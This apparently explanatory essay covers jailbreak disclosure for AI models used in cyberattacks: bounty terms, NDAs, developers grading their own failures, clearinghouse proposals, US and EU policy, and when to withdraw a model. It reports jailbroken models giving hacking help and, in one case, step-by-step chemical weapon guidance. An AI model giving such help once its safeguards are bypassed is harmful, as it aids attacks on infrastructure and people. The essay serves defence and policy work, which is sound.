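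If an intrusion takes a skilled attacker two weeks, they would have little reason to spend that time on a town of 5,000 people when they could try a city of a million. But if AI agents can work on 200 such towns at once, an attacker could target as many people as live in the city, with far fewer people guarding the systems.

The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the towns don't share a single control system. Each has its own pumps, pipes and wiring, so an attacker who got into 200 office networks might know how to disrupt the water in only a few. But towns that bought the same controller from the same supplier could have the same weakness, as the French supermarkets did.

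Small utilities are also less likely to get the best defensive tools. A utility without security staff is unlikely to apply for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, which covers tests of industrial systems, and might have no one to act on the findings. It would depend on its suppliers or on security companies that use the models on its behalf.

The first fixes for such a utility are cheap. It can change default passwords, take controllers off the public internet and make sure someone still knows how to run the pumps by hand. Monitoring of the kind Dragos recommends would also help, but only if someone is available to respond to alarms day and night.

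## Who should judge a jailbreak, and who must act on it?

A water utility can change its passwords, but it can't fix the AI model an attacker is using. If the model runs on its developer's computers, only the developer can block the jailbreak, and someone has to report it first. How easy it is to report a jailbreak depends on the company and the kind of harm involved.

### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

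Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned in July 2026. Anyone can submit a finding through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other firms. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Gleave describe the channel's terms in their August essay on jailbreak disclosure. Researchers are unpaid and don't sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers. Anthropic also promised that a team would monitor its key channels around the clock.

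Anthropic is far more restrictive about biology. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers about biological threats. Applicants need Anthropic's approval and must sign an NDA. They may reveal that they took part, but they need the company's permission to disclose what they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

In July, OpenAI made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must again sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covers every prompt, response, finding and communication. OpenAI also has a safety bounty that is public, which excluded jailbreaks when it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), though the company may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly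 to harm and have a clear fix.

| Channel | Date of terms | Jailbreaks accepted | NDA | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | July–August 2026 | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | No | None |
| Anthropic, biology | Spring 2026 | Universal ones, from approved applicants | Yes | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | July 2026 | Universal ones, from approved applicants | Yes | $50,000 |
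| OpenAI, public safety bounty | March 2026 | Generally none | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | August 2026 | None in their disclosure programmes, where these exist | Not applicable | Not applicable |

On these terms, a researcher who got GPT-5.6 to help with hacking had no OpenAI programme that clearly welcomed the report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the case when they write that no safe way to disclose jailbreaks exists outside the bounty programmes. In May, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty but gave researchers an email address for reporting them. In January it also had a public form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal biology jailbreaks.

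Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days and not to sue people who look for them in good faith, but someone who reports a jailbreak by email can't be sure that either promise applies. Testing for harmful answers may itself break a company's usage rules.

### Developers grading their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that developers decide how serious their own failures are. Developers often use rubrics that outsiders can't see, and one company may give its top severity rating to a finding that barely interests another. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood expert testing, so a high rating embarrasses them. A written record of the danger could also help someone sue them later. The researcher's NDA then prevents them from asking anyone else to check the rating.

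The incentives are clear, but there is little public evidence that companies act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Companies do listen to Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but they dispute severity and set their own timetables for fixes. These experiences show neglect and disagreement, but not that a company knowingly scored a jailbreak too low, which would be very hard for an outsider to prove while the rubrics and reports remain secret.

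Researchers have the opposite incentive, because a more serious finding brings them more money and attention. An independent grader would be a check on both sides.

Anthropic's draft CJS scale partly addresses the problem by publishing criteria for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want other developers to join, but they also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. The company would keep control of its product, but others could see if it repeatedly graded jailbreaks too low.

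They would also narrow the NDAs. Researchers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They could also notify governments and other affected developers. This seems a good compromise, because the public needs to know that a model failed and how long the repair took, but doesn't need a working jailbreak.

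### An independent clearinghouse

Software security has had a coordinating body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It takes reports of software flaws, contacts the affected makers and coordinates publication, so no single maker can suppress a finding indefinitely.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar organisation for jailbreaks:

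1. It would accept reports all year and check who was submitting them.
2. Specialists would help it grade each report against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers.
3. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy for repairs.
4. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from money the developers provided, and release statistics on severity and repair times.

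Notifying every affected company at once may be the biggest improvement. Under the current NDAs, it is unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may tell a second company whose model has the same weakness. This restriction therefore does the most damage when a jailbreak works on many companies' models.

Part of a system for reporting AI flaws already exists. In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into the CERT Coordination Center's process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond to those reports.

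Jailbreaks differ from software flaws in how long they may need to stay secret. Software makers often get months before a flaw is published because they have to write a fix and customers have to install it. A developer that runs its own model can block a jailbreak for everyone in a single update, so the secrecy period could be much shorter. Delaying publication of a jailbreak in an open-weight model would give other developers and likely victims time to prepare, but it wouldn't fix copies people had already downloaded.

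A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many of the world's strongest models, which would make it an obvious target for spies and criminals. If developers paid for it, they could threaten to withdraw their money after an unwelcome rating. Strong security and funding fixed several years ahead would reduce these problems but not remove them.

### Google's objection

Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

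Evidence supports both positions. AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, so fixing the reported ones didn't solve the underlying problem. But Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train and deploy a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique almost every time.

Google's argument is also a weak reason to refuse reports. A developer needs to know about a flaw even if fixing it will take a year, because the developer can watch for people exploiting the flaw in the meantime.

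Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools and found them badly suited to reporting jailbreaks. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form covers unlawful content, but Google doesn't guarantee that it will act on a report. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer, and neither lets the user explain the method that produced it.

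### Sharing between competitors

Developers already exchange some of this information privately. Since March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum has run a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, its members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures.

The Forum's director told Congress in June that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had joined the agreement. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), he argued that strengthening channels people already trust would be faster than creating new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public.

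He is probably right about speed, since engineers who already know each other can pass on a warning within hours. But the Forum's members don't include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, or the Chinese companies behind the strongest open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers. The public also can't learn from a private exchange whether companies grade their failures honestly, so the exchange would complement a clearinghouse but not replace it.

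### The US order of June 2

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security ten days before his government restricted Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that chose to take part. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 as Gold Eagle.

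Gold Eagle handles vulnerabilities in ordinary software, so it isn't the jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Its job is to stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches, confirm what they find and decide which repairs are most urgent. If a jailbroken model found a new flaw in a widely used program, the AI developer would have to block the jailbreak and the program's maker would have to fix the flaw. Gold Eagle could help with the second task.

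It can't force anyone to make that repair. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations choose what to patch first.

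The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing advanced models. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. If developers used the full period, officials would see a model like Mythos 5 before Project Glasswing's members did.

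The order specifies that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The Commerce Department was still able to require a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 because it relied on export control law instead. A developer that cooperates under the voluntary system therefore can't be sure its model will stay available.

### Government testers

Anthropic made further commitments when the government lifted the controls on June 30. It promised officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, to let them test the resulting fixes, and to join the new clearinghouse.

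Access to the safeguards matters because tests with them switched off, like AISI's on Zero Energy, can't show how hard a jailbreak is to find.

These arrangements are voluntary, and companies can choose which models to share. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Yet in its June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) called for governments to require developers to test their most capable models, bring in external evaluators and disclose incidents. A legal duty would make access less dependent on a company's schedule or its relations with a particular government.

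CNAS would give government testers a larger role. Under its proposal, CAISI and the NSA would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models, rate them and authorise publication. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

Testing each attack on several models would have helped with Fable 5, where the main question was the capability gain. But the NSA also uses software flaws to gather intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a useful technique secret. CAISI is part of the department that restricted Fable 5, so its testers may find it harder to contradict their leaders. It would be better for an independent body to grade jailbreaks with help from government testers, and for officials to decide separately whether to use their legal powers.

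### The EU's legal duties

The EU has gone further than the US in turning voluntary practices into law. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must try to defeat their own safeguards, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

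A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply and lists help with cyberattacks among the risks they must assess. Under the code, developers have two days to submit an initial report if a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm generally isn't a "serious incident" under the Act. The word "irreversible" narrows the infrastructure category further. It might exclude a blackout like Ukraine's in 2015, which crews reversed in about six hours, unless it qualified on other grounds, such as deaths or serious property damage. The duty to report incidents therefore does little to reveal dangerous jailbreaks early. The duties to test models and reduce risks are more useful for that. FAR.AI tests models after release on behalf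 of the EU's AI Office, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Gleave also sits on the scientific panel that advises on the Act.

### Choosing a response

CNAS recommends stronger and faster responses to more dangerous jailbreaks, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. The choice of response also depends on which measures would work.

| Response | Who can do it | When it makes sense | Main cost |
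|---|---|---|---|
| Block the technique | Developer | Almost always, if the jailbreak gives any real help | More harmless requests blocked |
| Warn infrastructure operators | Governments, industry bodies or the developer | Attackers may already have a usable exploit, or a repair will take time | False alarms, and possible clues for attackers |
| Limit risky functions to verified users | Developer | The jailbreak is broad and has no quick fix | Unverified defenders lose help |
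| Withdraw the model | Developer, or a government with the legal power | The danger is severe and nothing narrower works | Everyone loses the model |

Two jailbreaks with the same rating can need different responses. If the developer can block one within an hour, withdrawing the model would achieve very little. If the other exploits something the developer can't fix for months, restricting access may be the only way to stop it. For an open-weight model, the only remaining options may be to warn possible victims and help them protect their systems.

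A warning to operators can leave out the jailbreak. A power company needs to know which equipment is at risk, what an intrusion might look like and how to protect equipment that it can't patch yet. Zorz reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results. That is reasonable advice about a general rise in capability, but it is too vague for an attack already under way.

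It is also unclear who would deliver an urgent warning in the US. CISA normally works with infrastructure operators, but Geller (2026) reported in October that the agency had no visible role in the government's newest AI security project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

### Acting quickly without disarming defenders

The argument for withdrawing a model before investigating a reported jailbreak is that the model can be restored later, but stolen data can't be recovered. But suppose the jailbreak has a 5% chance of being severe, a severe jailbreak causes $100 million in damage each day the model stays up, and withdrawing the model costs its users $10 million a day. Leaving it up for a day of testing would then cost $5 million on average, less than the $10 million cost of withdrawing it. At a 20% chance of severity, leaving it up would cost $20 million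 on average, so withdrawing it would be better.

In this invented example, a mistaken one-day withdrawal costs $10 million and a mistaken 18-day withdrawal, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, $180 million. The length of a withdrawal can therefore matter more than the first decision, so officials who want to act quickly should have testers ready to start the same day.

If other models can do the same work, a jailbreak gives attackers little, but defenders also lose little when the model goes offline. The usual baseline argument therefore doesn't settle whether to withdraw it. The decision is harder when a model can do work that others can't. Pogorelec cites Anthropic's report that, according to an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Defenders would stop finding those bugs during a withdrawal,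 but a severe jailbreak could let attackers find them if the model stayed online.

Verified access is the best way to resolve this conflict, because it lets a developer treat the two groups differently. Every tier of Anthropic's verification programme now includes Mythos 5.2. If someone found a severe jailbreak of Fable 5.2, Anthropic could tighten or withdraw that public model while verified defenders kept using Mythos 5.2. The June order, by contrast, cut off vetted defenders too.

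Defenders who haven't applied would still lose out, and an emergency is a bad time to apply. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models already hamper security teams responding to live attacks. He writes for Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, but his concern is sensible. A hospital that relies on one public model during an attack should have another way to analyse its logs if that model starts refusing requests or becomes unavailable.

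Developers can also start with a broad fix and refine it later. Anthropic could widen Fable's safety margin for a few days, then replace that margin with a more precise classifier. Refinement can restore much of the access users lose. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests, a larger drop than in biology.

A government that orders a withdrawal should state what evidence would end it. Outsiders couldn't tell in June whether Anthropic had to block one technique, prove that no similar technique existed or satisfy some other concern, because there was no such statement. The company can block one technique in days or weeks, but no developer has shown that it can rule out all similar ones.
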